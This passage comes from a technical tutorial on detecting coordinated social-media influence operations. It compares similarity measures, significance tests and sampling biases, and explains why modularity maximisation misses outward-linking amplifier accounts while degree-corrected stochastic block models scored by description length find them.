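where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, an item that five of them used has a factor of 5.3, and one that 500 used has a factor of 1.1. Each account then has a list of weighted counts, one for each item. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions and 0 if they had nothing in common.

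Iannucci and colleagues instead discount popular items by dividing each shared item's contribution by n − 1, where n is the number of accounts that used it. An item that two accounts used counts fully, and one that 101 accounts used counts a hundredth as much.

Two accounts that share a link within seconds of each other are more suspicious than two that share it a month apart, so analysts count matching actions within time windows. The windows in the survey by Mannocci and colleagues run from one second to 11 days. If each window starts where the last one ends, two actions a minute apart can fall on either side of the boundary and go uncounted, so many analysts let windows overlap. For the British data, the researchers started a six-hour window every five hours, so any two actions within an hour of each other share a window. Short windows work well for catching scripts that act at the same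 time, but an operator can evade them by making agents wait for random intervals.

Iannucci and colleagues replace the time window with a gradual decay. Two matching actions separated by a time t count e^(−βt) as much as simultaneous ones. If β is 0.1 per minute, actions a minute apart keep about 90% of the weight and actions an hour apart keep about 0.2%. They set β separately for each kind of action, at the value that gives the graph the highest modularity. The analyst doesn't have to guess a timescale, but the method favours whichever one makes accounts look most clustered, and uncoordinated accounts, such as football fans reacting to the same match, would cluster on some timescale too.

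### How active an account must be

If two accounts have each reposted only one post, and it is the same post, their similarity is 1. To avoid such cases, analysts usually require a minimum number of actions per account, often ten. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), for example, excluded accounts with fewer than ten posts, as well as hashtags, links and reposts that fewer than two accounts had used or that appeared fewer than ten times.

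Minimum thresholds for posts and shared items remove many coordinated accounts. Silva and colleagues began with about 152,000 accounts from nine operations and their comparison groups. They required at least ten relevant posts per account, at least ten accounts per item, and at least ten such items per account. About 10,000 accounts passed, including half of the operations' accounts (4,937 of 9,822) and 3.5% of the ordinary ones. The detector could not find the other half of the operations' accounts because they had been removed before it ran.

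A minimum activity threshold would miss an operator who uses each account only once or twice. Jahn and Rendsvig (2023), in *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data*, set no minimum and grouped accounts in Danish political discussions that had liked exactly the same posts, even if that was only one post. The method found several large groups, including accounts whose likes the researchers had bought from online vendors. They could not establish whether the other groups were coordinated, and coincidence is hard to rule out when each account has only one like.

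### Testing overlap against chance

Very active accounts present the opposite problem, because they overlap with almost everyone. Pacheco and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2020 but left it for later work. The test shuffles the two-sided graph many times and checks how often chance alone produces as much similarity as the real data. Silva and colleagues built the test and published the results in October 2026.

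They write each kind of action as a two-column list, with an account and an item in each row. They keep the account column fixed and shuffle the item column. Every account still acts as often as before and every item is still as popular, but the connection between particular accounts and particular items is gone. Repeating the full shuffle for every pair would take too long, so the researchers approximate it by drawing 100,000 random pairs of accounts with the same activity levels as the real pair. The pair's p-value is

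p = (1 + b) / (1 + 100,000),

where b is the number of random pairs at least as similar as the real one. A small p-value means that activity and popularity alone would rarely produce the overlap.

In this model, similarity rises with activity alone. For two equally active accounts that used hashtags at random, the median similarity was about 0.2 when each had used ten hashtags and above 0.9 when each had used 500. In data from a Cuban operation, two real pairs of accounts had a similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, while the more active pair had one above 0.9, meaning that random hashtag use would usually have made those two accounts more similar than they were. A fixed similarity cut-off would treat both pairs the same way.

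To rank accounts, the researchers combined the p-values across reposts, hashtags and links, then across each account's partners. They tried eight ways of doing so. The best on average multiplied the p-values at both stages and had a mean AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The average hides very different results:

| Operation | Operation accounts that passed the filters | Ordinary accounts that passed | AUC |
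|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 of 578 | 104 of 6,327 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 of 503 | 1,505 of 30,099 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 227 of 786 | 358 of 21,137 | 0.93 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2,822 of 3,658 | 450 of 10,545 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 of 210 | 113 of 2,240 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 124 of 699 | 1,106 of 42,120 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 227 of 2,519 | 283 of 7,612 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 313 of 660 | 416 of 5,015 | 0.60 |
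| Iran 6 | 148 of 209 | 700 of 16,885 | 0.34 |

For Iran 6, six of the eight variants scored below 0.5, so they ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's own. One possible reason is that the shuffle ignores topics. People interested in the same subject share more hashtags and links than random users do, and the test counts that as evidence of coordination.

The combined scores are useful for ranking, but they are not probabilities, because neither the three kinds of action nor an account's many partners are independent. The test also estimates an item's popularity from data that include the operation's activity. The operation's accounts made up 86% of the Emirati dataset after filtering, so the items they pushed looked popular and overlap on those items looked less surprising. The method ignores timing and replies, though replies would be the most useful evidence of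 accounts crowding other people's threads.

### Patterns that come from the way analysts collect data

The way an analyst collects accounts can create patterns in the graph. Suppose an analyst suspects that someone is artificially boosting a politician, and collects only the reposts of the politician's posts, which come from 500 accounts. The interaction graph then has an edge from each account to the politician and none among the 124,750 pairs of reposters. This is the pattern of outward amplifiers, but it would appear even if the 500 were ordinary supporters who repost each other every day. In a co-action graph, which links accounts that reposted the same account, all 500 are linked to each other because reposting the politician was the condition for entering the data.

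A zero in a block matrix can mean that two groups never interact or that the analyst never looked for links between them. Block models fitted to surveys have the same problem, because links between two people whom nobody interviewed go unobserved. *missSBM* (2019), a software package for block models with missing data, covers several ways of sampling a network, including snowball sampling, which starts with a first batch of people and follows their links to others. It also covers cases where the chance of observing someone depends on their block, as it would if a platform had suspended part of an operation before the analyst collected the data. In *Variational Inference for Stochastic Block Models from Sampled Data* (2017), Tabouy, Barbillon and Chiquet fitted models to a network of farmers' seed exchanges and a network of proteins, and the interpretation depended considerably on the sampling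 process they assumed.

Collecting by hashtag creates a similar problem, since everyone in the data used one of the hashtags. For the British election data, the researchers deleted the 13 hashtags and four account names they had used to collect it, including Boris Johnson's and Jeremy Corbyn's. This was sensible for their purpose, but it also removed from the mention graph any group whose shared trait was repeatedly tagging Johnson or Corbyn.

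The most widely used labelled data has this kind of bias too. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) matched 26 operations that Twitter had exposed with 303,000 comparison accounts. The data includes the complete history of every operation account, often covering years, but only up to 100 posts from each comparison account, taken from days when it used the operation's hashtags. Operation accounts had many more chances to overlap with each other and to pass a minimum-activity filter, which probably explains part of why half of them survived in Silva and colleagues' study, compared with 3.5% of comparison accounts.

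The bias also affects an interaction graph built from this data. In the median dataset, comparison accounts had reposted, mentioned or replied to only 17% of the accounts that the operation had engaged with. The other 83% would look like accounts that only the operation engaged with, but their usual audience may be missing from the data. Seckin and colleagues warn about this mismatch and suggest choosing operation and comparison accounts with similar periods of activity.

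Limits on platform data also distort the graph. Jahn and Rendsvig describe how Twitter used to release only the 100 most recent accounts to like or repost a post. An analyst who checked a popular post once would have missed most of the overlap between accounts, so their script checked repeatedly to catch more of it.

X, Bluesky and similar platforms credit every repost to the original author, which still distorts most repost data. If the members of a ring pass an outsider's post from one to the next, the data link each member to the outsider but not to the other members. An assortative group then looks like a set of accounts that amplify outsiders.

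In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) measured how missing steps in repost chains affect clustering. They guessed the missing steps in 10,000 chains from Twitter and 4,710 from Bluesky by drawing a probable source for each repost at random from the accounts that had already shared the post, favouring those with many followers and those that had shared it recently. They repeated this 100 times for each of nine settings of the two preferences. Then they ran the same modularity algorithm on the platform's version of the graph and on the reconstructed ones, and measured how similar the resulting groups were on a scale from 0 to 1.

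| | Platform's graph, algorithm run again | Reconstructed graphs |
|---|---|---|
| **Twitter** | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| **Bluesky** | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Nobody outside the platforms can check which version of the graph is more accurate, and even a platform cannot always know which of several reposts prompted the next one. Modularity does not help to choose between them, because it was about 0.9 for both kinds of graph. An analyst can at least build several versions and see which suspicious groups appear in all of them.

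## Running modularity maximisation, and why it misses groups that link outward

Once the graph is built, most analysts divide it into groups by maximising modularity, written Q. Q is the share of edges inside groups, minus the share expected if the edges were placed at random while every account kept its degree. The method handles groups that link outward poorly because of this formula, so a better search algorithm does not help.

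### How Q scores a division

Q is a sum with one term for each group:

Q = Σ [e/m − γ(d/2m)²]

Here m is the number of edges in the graph, e is the number of edges inside the group, and d is the group's total degree, the sum of its members' degrees. The resolution parameter γ (gamma) is 1 in the original definition.

The first part of each term is the share of edges that have both ends in the group, and the second is the share expected by chance. The m edges have 2m ends, and d of those ends belong to the group's members. If the ends paired up at random, an edge would have both ends in the group with probability (d/2m)². Putting all accounts in one group scores 0 when γ is 1, so an analyst cannot get a high score just by making groups larger.

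Newman (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, explains why the chance model keeps the degrees. Two very active accounts are more likely to share an edge than two quiet ones, whatever groups they belong to. If the model left out the degrees, differences in activity would look like group structure.

*Bad Communities with High Modularity* (Kehagias and Pitsoulis, 2018) points out that the two parts of the formula conflict. The first favours a few large groups with few edges between them, while the second favours many groups with roughly equal total degrees. A higher γ gives the second part more weight, which produces smaller groups.

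### Louvain and Leiden

An analyst cannot try every division, because the number of divisions grows exponentially with the number of accounts. Brandes, Delling and colleagues proved in *Maximizing Modularity is hard* that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast algorithm that always finds the best division. Analysts instead use algorithms that find a good division.

The best known is Louvain, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, introduced. It calls its groups communities and works as follows:

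1. Put every account in a community of its own.
2. Go through the accounts one at a time. For each, calculate how Q would change if the account joined each of its neighbours' communities, and make the best move if it raises Q. Repeat until no single move helps.
3. Turn each community into one node of a new, smaller graph. Add up the edges between two communities to get the weight of the edge between their nodes.
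4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the new graph until nothing changes.

Step 2 is fast because a lone account with degree k that joins a community changes Q by

(edges to the community)/m − γ × k × (total degree of the community)/(2m²).

Calculating how much modularity changes when an account moves to another community requires only the account's own edges and one running total per community. In 2008, the Louvain algorithm divided a graph of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. On a well-known network of 34 karate club members, it found six communities in the first pass, merged them into four in the second and stopped in the third.

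In step 2, an account can join only a neighbour's community, and outward amplifiers that don't link to each other aren't neighbours. They can end up in the same community only through other accounts, most often the targets they share.

Louvain can produce communities whose parts are not connected to each other, a defect that went largely unnoticed for ten years. This can happen when the only account linking two halves of a community moves elsewhere. The halves can stay in the same community because moving any single account out would not increase modularity. Once step 3 has turned the community into a node, the algorithm can no longer split it, so an analyst could mistake two unrelated rings for one operation. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected in this way and up to 25% were badly connected.

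Their algorithm, Leiden, adds a step between the moving and the merging:

1. Move single accounts as Louvain does, but after the first round revisit only accounts whose neighbours have moved.
2. Within each community, start again from single accounts and build sub-communities. Only accounts with good connections to the rest of the community can merge. The algorithm picks at random among the merges that raise Q, favouring larger gains.
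3. Turn the sub-communities into the nodes of the new graph, with those from the same community starting out together. They can separate later.

Leiden guarantees connected communities and usually finds higher modularity (Q) than Louvain. On a network of 317,080 computer scientists linked by joint papers, Leiden's best Q was 0.839 and Louvain's was 0.826. But Leiden maximises the same score, so it also misses groups that link outward.

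### Where the method does well

Modularity maximisation keeps the invented reposting ring separate, because merging its 50 accounts with everyone else would lower Q by 0.077. The method also suits the dense clusters that shared targets create in co-action graphs.

Blondel and colleagues tested Louvain on the calls of 2.6 million customers of a Belgian phone company. In 35 of the 36 communities with more than 10,000 members, over 85% of the members spoke the same language, although the graph contained no information about language. They also generated graphs of 128 nodes in four equal groups. Louvain placed 98% of the nodes correctly when nodes averaged six links outside their group, and 67% when they averaged eight.

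The method is popular because it is fast, it is available in free software, and it does not require the analyst to choose the number of groups in advance. Kehagias and Pitsoulis dispute this last advantage, because the number of groups that maximises Q can be far too low or far too high.

### The rule for merging two groups

Suppose groups r and s have total degrees d_r and d_s, with e_rs edges between them. Merging them adds those edges to the internal share, an increase of e_rs/m. It also changes the chance term, because the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares. The net change in Q, with γ set to 1, is

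e_rs/m − d_r d_s/(2m²).

Merging the two groups raises Q whenever they share more edges than the d_r d_s/(2m) expected by chance, as Arthur (2024) also notes in *Constraints on Meso-Scale Structure in Complex Networks*. This holds even if neither group has any internal edges, so two groups that only engage each other easily meet the condition.

Amplifiers are worth finding because they have many more edges to their targets than chance would give, but those same edges make modularity maximisation favour merging the two groups.

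### Why an empty group always breaks up

A group with no internal edges and total degree d contributes only −γ(d/2m)² to Q. Splitting it into single accounts loses no internal edges, and it raises Q whenever at least two of the accounts have edges, because the squares of the separate degrees add up to less than the square of their sum. Brandes and colleagues used this argument in their proof.

This holds for every positive γ, because lowering γ shrinks the gain but never removes it. So no setting of the resolution parameter can make such a group a community in the division with the highest Q.

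A similar argument covers groups with a few internal edges. If a group has fewer internal edges than expected by chance, splitting it in two by a coin toss for each account raises Q on average, so at least one split must raise Q. The outward amplifiers in the earlier example had fewer internal edges than expected, so a partition that maximises Q could not keep them as one community either.

*The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph* (2018) notes that every community is connected when Q is at its maximum, which rules out a group of accounts with no edges between them. This guarantee no longer holds if the analyst fixes the number of groups, but a group with no internal edges still contributes only a penalty to Q, so maximising Q does not favour it.

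Replacing Q with another score may not help. Traag and colleagues also describe the Constant Potts Model, which scores each group by its internal edges minus γ times the number of pairs of members. A group of 100 accounts with no edges between them scores −4,950γ, while the same accounts score zero if each is in its own group.

### A network with 100 amplifiers

The following invented network has 10,000 edges. There are 100 amplifiers (A) and 20 targets (T), and the remaining accounts are ordinary (O). Each cell gives the number of edges:

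| | Amplifiers | Targets | Ordinary | Total degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amplifiers** | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| **Targets** | 1,000 | 50 | 750 | 1,850 |
| **Ordinary** | 200 | 750 | 8,000 | 16,950 |

Internal edges count twice in a group's total degree, since both ends belong to the group. On average, an amplifier has ten edges to targets and two to ordinary accounts.

If the analyst keeps the three groups apart, 8,050 of the 10,000 edges are internal, a share of 0.805. The shares expected by chance are (1,200/20,000)² for the amplifiers, (1,850/20,000)² for the targets and (16,950/20,000)² for the ordinary accounts, which add up to 0.730. Q is therefore 0.075. Other divisions give:

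| Division | Q |
|---|---|
| A, T and O apart | 0.075 |
| Each amplifier alone, with T and O apart | 0.078 |
| A and T together, O apart | 0.163 |
| A and O together, T apart | −0.007 |
| T and O together, A apart | −0.007 |
| Everyone together | 0 |

The correct division has lower modularity than the one that puts the amplifiers with the accounts they target. Merging the two groups adds 0.1 for the 1,000 edges between them and subtracts only 0.011 for the edges expected by chance. Merging would lower modularity only if γ exceeded 9. At that value, the ordinary accounts would score about −5.7 as a single community, so they would break into fragments at a γ far below the one that separates the amplifiers from their targets. Even above 9, the amplifiers could not form a community of their own. A degree-corrected SBM keeps the amplifiers and targets apart on these numbers.

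The resulting community of 120 accounts has 1,050 internal edges, about 4.5 times as many as expected by chance, so it looks like a strongly assortative ring. The targets are its best-connected accounts, averaging 55 internal edges each compared with 10 for an amplifier, so an analyst who started with the most central accounts would investigate the targets first.

The merged community would be correct if the operator also controlled the targets, as in the earlier seeder and eBay examples, but Q gives the same result whether or not the operator controls them.

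Modularity maximisation can also split one operator's amplifiers between communities. Suppose half of the targets belong to a large conservative community and the other half to an equally large progressive one. An amplifier with six edges into the first and four into the second joins the first, and one with the opposite counts joins the second. The amplifiers are then divided by the politics of the people they reply to most, and no community consists mainly of amplifiers.

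### Keeping the direction of replies

Keeping the direction of replies changes the chance term. In the directed version of Q, which Arthur also uses, each group's term is

e/m − (edges sent × edges received)/m².

Suppose nobody replies to the amplifiers, and all 750 edges between targets and ordinary accounts point towards the targets. The amplifiers then send 1,200 edges and receive none, so their chance term is zero. Splitting them up no longer raises Q, but it does not lower Q either.

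Merging the amplifiers with the targets still raises Q under the directed chance model, from 0.087 with the three groups apart to 0.165. That model predicts about 216 edges from amplifiers to targets, and the network has 1,000. Accounting for direction changes the number of edges expected by chance, but only edges inside a group add to Q.

An analyst can also cluster a two-sided graph without projecting it, using the version of Q defined in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* (2007). The communities can contain nodes from both sides, but this is less of a problem because the analyst already knows which nodes sent replies and which received them.

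### Small groups that merge

The merging rule can also combine distinct assortative groups. When a single edge connects two groups and the product of their total degrees is below 2m, the number of edges expected between them by chance is less than one. Merging them then raises Q, however dense each group is. This is called the resolution limit. For two groups of equal total degree, it applies when each group's total degree is below √(2m). Newman notes that modularity maximisation also fails when the true number of groups exceeds about √(2m).

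The filtered mention graph of the British election had 1.3 million edges, so the threshold is about 1,600 if each edge counts once. Two rings of 40 accounts, with an edge between every pair inside each ring, would each have a total degree of about 1,560. That is below the threshold, so a single accidental mention between the rings would be enough for modularity maximisation to merge them.

Blondel and colleagues tried Louvain on a ring of 30 groups of five nodes. Every pair of nodes inside a group had an edge, and one edge connected each group to the next. The first pass found all 30 groups. The second merged them into 15 pairs, because doing so raises Q from 0.876 to 0.888. Blondel and colleagues suggest that the intermediate results may be meaningful too, so an analyst who uses Louvain should save the communities from every pass.

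Raising γ lowers the threshold, but the same γ applies to the whole graph. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, showed that a γ high enough to keep small groups apart can split large groups that have no internal divisions. Their example had two groups of 13 nodes each, with every node linked to all others in its group, and a larger group whose nodes had an average of 100 random edges each. A single edge joined each pair of groups. When the larger group had more than about 230 nodes, no γ kept the two small groups apart without splitting the large one.

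The conflict depends on the sizes and densities of the groups, and a larger surrounding network does not remove it. Social media graphs usually contain both small rings and large audiences, so analysts are likely to run into this problem.

### Groups that are not there

Q measures how much better a division does than chance only if the division was chosen before seeing the edges. Maximisation uses the edges to search a vast number of divisions and reports the one with the highest Q. Even in a random graph, some sets of accounts always happen to have more internal edges than expected, and the search finds them.

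The best division of a random graph into two groups has a Q of about 0.17 if every account has 20 edges, according to a formula by Reichardt and Bornholdt that Lancichinetti and Fortunato use. That is higher than the 0.163 in the worked network, where the groups are real. Allowing more than two groups raises Q further. On one random graph in which every account had the same degree, maximising Q produced 15 communities that looked distinct, even though the edges were placed at random.

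Maximising Q can also cause the opposite error, merging real groups. In a graph generated by a block model with 30 groups, maximising Q found 18 groups, while fitting a block model recovered the original groups. Both errors can occur in the same graph, with real groups merged in one part and random edges split into false communities in another.

Kehagias and Pitsoulis give non-random examples, using graphs made of separate chains in which each node connects only to the nodes before and after it. The natural groups are the whole chains, since there is no reason to cut a chain at any particular edge. But cutting the chains into equal pieces can raise Q, and Q can come arbitrarily close to 1 for a division that has almost nothing in common with the natural one. For instance, a single chain of 100 edges has a Q of 0 as one group and about 0.81 in ten equal pieces.

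A high modularity score (Q) is not evidence of coordination, or even of groups. A useful check is to shuffle the edges many times while keeping the degrees, maximise Q on each shuffled graph, and compare the scores. If the real graph scores no higher, chance could explain its communities. If it scores much higher, the edges are not random, but the comparison does not identify which communities are real. The number of communities is also a poor guide. Across 263 real networks, the number that modularity maximisation found correlated strongly with the number it found after shuffling.

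Many different divisions can also have nearly the same Q. Running the algorithm repeatedly, with accounts in different orders, shows which groups depend on the order. But groups that recur are not necessarily real, because repeated runs on a random graph can also produce many of the same accidental clusters.

### The block model behind Q

Newman's 2016 paper shows which kind of network modularity maximisation is suited to. He started with the planted partition model, an SBM with one rate for edges inside groups and one for edges between groups. In the degree-corrected version, the expected number of edges between two accounts is the chance value from Q multiplied by ω_in if they share a group, or by ω_out if they do not. A rate of 3 means three times as many edges as chance.

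The likelihood of a division is the probability that the model, given that division, would generate the observed graph. Newman took its logarithm, inserted the two rates and rearranged the terms:

log-likelihood = B × Q + C, with γ = (ω_in − ω_out) / (ln ω_in − ln ω_out).

B and C depend on the rates but not on the division. If the rates are known and ω_in is the larger rate, B is positive, and the division with the highest Q also has the highest likelihood. Rates of 3 and 0.5, for example, give a γ of about 1.4. The usual value of 1 is incorrect in most cases.

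In practice, nobody knows the rates in advance, so Newman suggests starting with γ = 1, maximising Q, estimating the rates from the resulting groups, calculating a new γ and repeating. Across eight real networks, including dolphins, political blogs and student emails, the procedure gave γ values between 0.59 and 3.63.

The equivalence explains the failure with amplifiers. In the worked network, the actual number of edges divided by the number expected by chance is:

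| | Amplifiers | Targets | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amplifiers** | 0 | 9.0 | 0.20 |
| **Targets** | 9.0 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| **Ordinary** | 0.20 | 0.48 | 1.11 |

The planted partition model uses one rate for all the diagonal cells and another for the rest, so it cannot describe both an assortative group and an outward-linking group in the same graph. Newman's estimates of these rates for this division, relative to chance, are 1.10 and 0.72. They describe the ordinary accounts fairly well, but they imply that amplifiers engage each other slightly more than chance would predict, when amplifiers never engage each other at all. They also imply fewer edges between amplifiers and targets than chance would predict, when there are nine times as many.

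Updating γ does not solve this. Grouping amplifiers and targets together gives a new γ of about 0.71, which favours the merger slightly more than before.

### Why minimising Q is no general cure

If ω_out is larger than ω_in, B becomes negative, and the most likely division is the one with the lowest Q. Newman's *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* (2006) had already suggested minimising Q to find disassortative groups, and the equivalence gives the idea a firmer basis. Minimising Q suits a graph in which nearly all edges run between groups, such as one linking buyers only to sellers.

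A social media graph also contains ordinary communities, and minimisation breaks them up. In the worked network, splitting the ordinary accounts randomly in half lowers their contribution to Q from about 0.08 to about 0.04. Keeping the amplifiers apart from everyone else gives a Q of −0.007. Putting them with a random half of the ordinary accounts, and the targets with the other half, gives about −0.048. Minimisation therefore favours the second division, which mixes the amplifiers with hundreds of accounts they rarely engage.

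Searching separately for high Q and low Q would not fix this, because each search scores the entire graph. A method can detect the amplifiers only if it can treat their edges to the targets differently from the edges among ordinary accounts.

### How far the equivalence holds

Zhang and Peixoto (2020), in *Statistical inference of assortative community structures*, argue that Newman's equivalence is of little practical use. Obtaining Q requires setting each account's expected activity from its observed degree, which is consistent with fitting the planted partition model by maximum likelihood only if every group has the same total degree. In the worked network, the groups' total degrees are 1,200, 1,850 and 16,950.

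They also object to updating γ. When the analyst has to estimate the rates, B and C also change with the division, so maximising Q and adjusting γ leaves out part of the likelihood. Even a full maximum-likelihood fit would find false communities in random graphs, as maximising Q does, because adding groups can always improve the fit, much as a more complicated curve can always pass closer to a set of points.

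Zhang and Peixoto question whether Q is a sound way to fit the planted partition model. A better fit would not solve the problem with amplifiers, because the model cannot describe them. Their alternative keeps the model's two rates but adds a penalty for complexity. It avoids false groups, has no resolution limit and can replace Q in existing algorithms with about the same amount of computation. It is a better choice for an analyst looking only for rings, but with only two rates it still cannot describe amplifiers.

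Arthur instead changes how Q scores a division. In block modularity, the analyst specifies for each pair of groups whether to look for more or fewer edges than expected by chance. For the worked network, one could look for more edges between amplifiers and targets and among ordinary accounts, and fewer everywhere else. The correct division into three groups then scores 0.341, which is higher than the 0.327 for merging amplifiers with targets and looking for ordinary communities.

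The margin is small, and the analyst must set the number of groups in advance. Splitting a group never lowers the score if the analyst can choose the best pattern for every division, so the search would otherwise always favour more groups. Arthur also shows that this score becomes equivalent to the likelihood of a degree-corrected SBM if each pair of groups has its own rate instead of a simple "more" or "fewer". An analyst who makes that change is fitting a block model and still has to decide how many blocks the data can support.

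## Fitting a stochastic block model

An SBM has a separate edge rate for every pair of blocks, including each block paired with itself. It can therefore represent amplifiers that connect to their targets at a high rate and to each other at a low rate, as well as ordinary communities, whose members connect to each other at a higher rate than to other blocks. Fitting the model means finding the division of accounts into blocks that best explains the observed edges, with a penalty for using more blocks than the evidence supports.

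### The likelihood of a division

In the simplest SBM, the likelihood of a division of accounts into blocks is a product over all pairs of accounts. Each pair contributes a factor of p if it has an edge and 1 − p if it does not, where p is the edge probability for the two accounts' blocks.

The earlier graph of six accounts is small enough to work out by hand. The best-fitting rate between two blocks, or within one, is the share of possible pairs that have an edge. If the friends, journalists and amplifiers are separate blocks, the rate is 1 between the two friends, 1 between journalists and amplifiers, 0.25 between friends and journalists, and 0 elsewhere. Only the four friend-journalist pairs have a rate other than 0 or 1, so the likelihood is 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 0.105. With all six accounts in one block, the rate is 6/15 and the likelihood is 0.4⁶ × 0.6⁹, about 1 in 24,000.

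The likelihood alone cannot determine how many blocks to use. If each of the six accounts had its own block, every pair would have its own rate, either 0 or 1, and the likelihood would be 1, even though no accounts had been grouped together.

### Why the model must allow for activity

The simplest SBM assumes that all accounts in a block have the same expected degree. On social media, a few accounts have thousands of edges and most have a handful, so the model tends to group accounts by activity. Q avoids this problem because its chance term includes each account's degree.

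A simple stochastic block model can group nodes by how many links they have instead of by community. Karrer and Newman (2010), in *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks*, fitted one with two blocks to the links between 1,222 American political blogs, which other researchers had labelled as liberal or conservative. The model separated heavily linked blogs from lightly linked ones, and its blocks matched the labels with a score of 0.0001, on a scale where 0 means unrelated divisions and 1 means identical ones. A model that accounted for each blog's number of links (its degree) scored 0.72.

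They also generated graphs of 1,000 nodes in two groups, with some nodes having an expected degree of 10 and others 30. When half of the edges followed the groups and half were random, the corrected model recovered the groups with a score above 0.7. The simple model recovered none of the group structure, even when the search started from the correct groups, because dividing the nodes by degree had a higher likelihood.

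Their degree-corrected SBM gives each account its own activity level. If accounts i and j have degrees k_i and k_j and belong to blocks r and s, the expected number of edges between them is

k_i k_j × m_rs / (d_r d_s),

where m_rs is the number of edges between the blocks, and d_r and d_s are the blocks' total degrees. In the network with 100 amplifiers, an amplifier with 12 edges and a target with 100 would share 12 × 100 × 1,000 / (1,200 × 1,850), or about 0.54 edges. Chance would give 0.06. The expected number can exceed 1, because the model allows several edges between the same two accounts, such as repeated replies.

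The correction is not always worth its extra parameters. *Model Selection for Degree-corrected Block Models* (2012) found decisive evidence for it in the political blogs but a less clear case in the network of 34 karate club members. *Inferring modular network structure*, a guide from the free graph-analysis library graph-tool, includes an example where the correction makes the fit worse. The example is a network of 115 American college football teams, linked if they played each other. All the teams play about the same number of games, so there is little variation in degree to correct for. Coordinated accounts may also vary little in degree if software gives them all the same quota of replies. An analyst can fit both versions and compare them using a measure called description length.

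### Scoring the worked network

Karrer and Newman substituted the best-fitting rates into the likelihood of the degree-corrected model, took its logarithm and dropped the terms that are the same for every division. What remains is a score for a division:

½ Σ m_rs ln(2m × m_rs / (d_r d_s)).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of blocks, and m is the number of edges in the graph. When a block is paired with itself, m_rs counts each internal edge twice, once for each end. The sum also counts each pair of different blocks twice, as r with s and as s with r, so the factor of ½ makes every edge count once. The fraction inside the logarithm is the number of edges divided by the number expected by chance. A pair of blocks raises the score if it has more edges than expected and lowers it if it has fewer, except that a pair with no edges contributes nothing.

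For the network with 100 amplifiers, 20 targets and the ordinary accounts, the contributions in nats are:

| Pair of blocks | Edges | Expected by chance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifiers and targets | 1,000 | 111 | 2,198 |
| Amplifiers and ordinary | 200 | 1,017 | −325 |
| Within amplifiers | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Within targets | 50 | 86 | −27 |
| Targets and ordinary | 750 | 1,568 | −553 |
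| Within ordinary | 8,000 | 7,183 | 862 |

The total is about 2,155, and the largest contribution comes from the edges between amplifiers and targets.

Merging the amplifiers with their targets gives a block with 1,050 internal edges, which contribute 1,583 nats. The block's edges to ordinary accounts contribute −951 and the ordinary accounts still contribute 862, so the total is about 1,494. The merged block uses a single rate, 4.5 times chance, for pairs of accounts whose actual rates are 0, 0.6 and 9 times chance. Keeping the amplifiers in a separate block therefore gains 661 nats, although it lowered Q.

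Karrer and Newman also interpret the score, divided by the number of edges, as a measure of how much the block at one end of a random edge reveals about the block at the other end. In the worked network, this is about 0.22 nats per edge. The measure is never negative, and dividing a block further never lowers it.

### Description length and the number of blocks

Because more blocks never lower the score, an analyst needs to know what a block costs. Peixoto (2017), in *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling*, sets the price by measuring information. Stating that something with probability p has happened takes −ln p nats, so likely events take little to describe. The description length of a graph is

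Σ = −ln P(A | k, e, b) − ln P(k, e, b),

where A is the graph, b is the division into blocks, e is the table of edge counts between blocks, and k is the list of degrees. The first term is the information needed to state the edges once the model is known, and it falls as blocks are added. The second is the information needed to state the model itself, and it rises. The best division is the one with the smallest sum.

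In the six-account graph, using three blocks instead of one shortens the description of the edges by at most about 8 nats. Stating the blocks and their edge counts takes about 12 more nats, so a single block gives the shorter description overall. The graph was built to include amplifiers, but six edges are too little evidence to identify them.

In the worked network, separating the amplifiers from the targets improves the fit by 661 nats, while describing the extra block takes only about 80. About 52 of those 80 nats identify which 20 of the 120 accounts in the merged block are the targets, since there are C(120, 20) ways to choose them. The other 28 state the additional edge counts. Three blocks need six counts and two blocks need three, and each of the three additional counts can be anything up to 10,000, which takes about 9.2 nats to state.

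This estimate leaves out several terms:

- The score approximates the factorials in the exact likelihood. Here the difference is about 2 nats in favour of separation.
- Peixoto's formula for the edge counts charges about 23 nats for the larger table, not 28.
- Stating how many accounts are in each block costs a few more nats.
- The estimate omits the cost of stating each account's degree. If every way of sharing a block's edges among its members is equally likely, this takes about 504 nats for the merged block and 451 for the separate ones. Knowing that an account is a target already suggests that it has many edges.

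With these terms included, the three-block fit has the shorter description length by about 635 nats. If the analyst considered both fits equally plausible beforehand, this difference is the natural logarithm of the odds in favor of three blocks. A difference of 2.3 nats means odds of 10 to 1, and 635 nats leaves no practical doubt. However, the calculation assumes that edges are independent once the blocks are known. Replies in the same argument provoke one another, so the formula overstates the evidence in 1,000 real replies.

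Minimising description length protects against the false groups that modularity maximisation finds in random graphs, because dividing a random graph into blocks does not shorten its description. Peixoto found ten blocks in the football network that closely matched the teams' conferences. After he randomised the edges, the best fit was a single block.

Some uses of clustering don't need this protection. *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection* (Peixoto, 2021) suggests asking whether the conclusions would change if the network turned out to be random. That would matter to an analyst about to accuse a group of accounts of acting together, but not to an engineer dividing a circuit into parts with few wires between them.

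### Blocks within blocks

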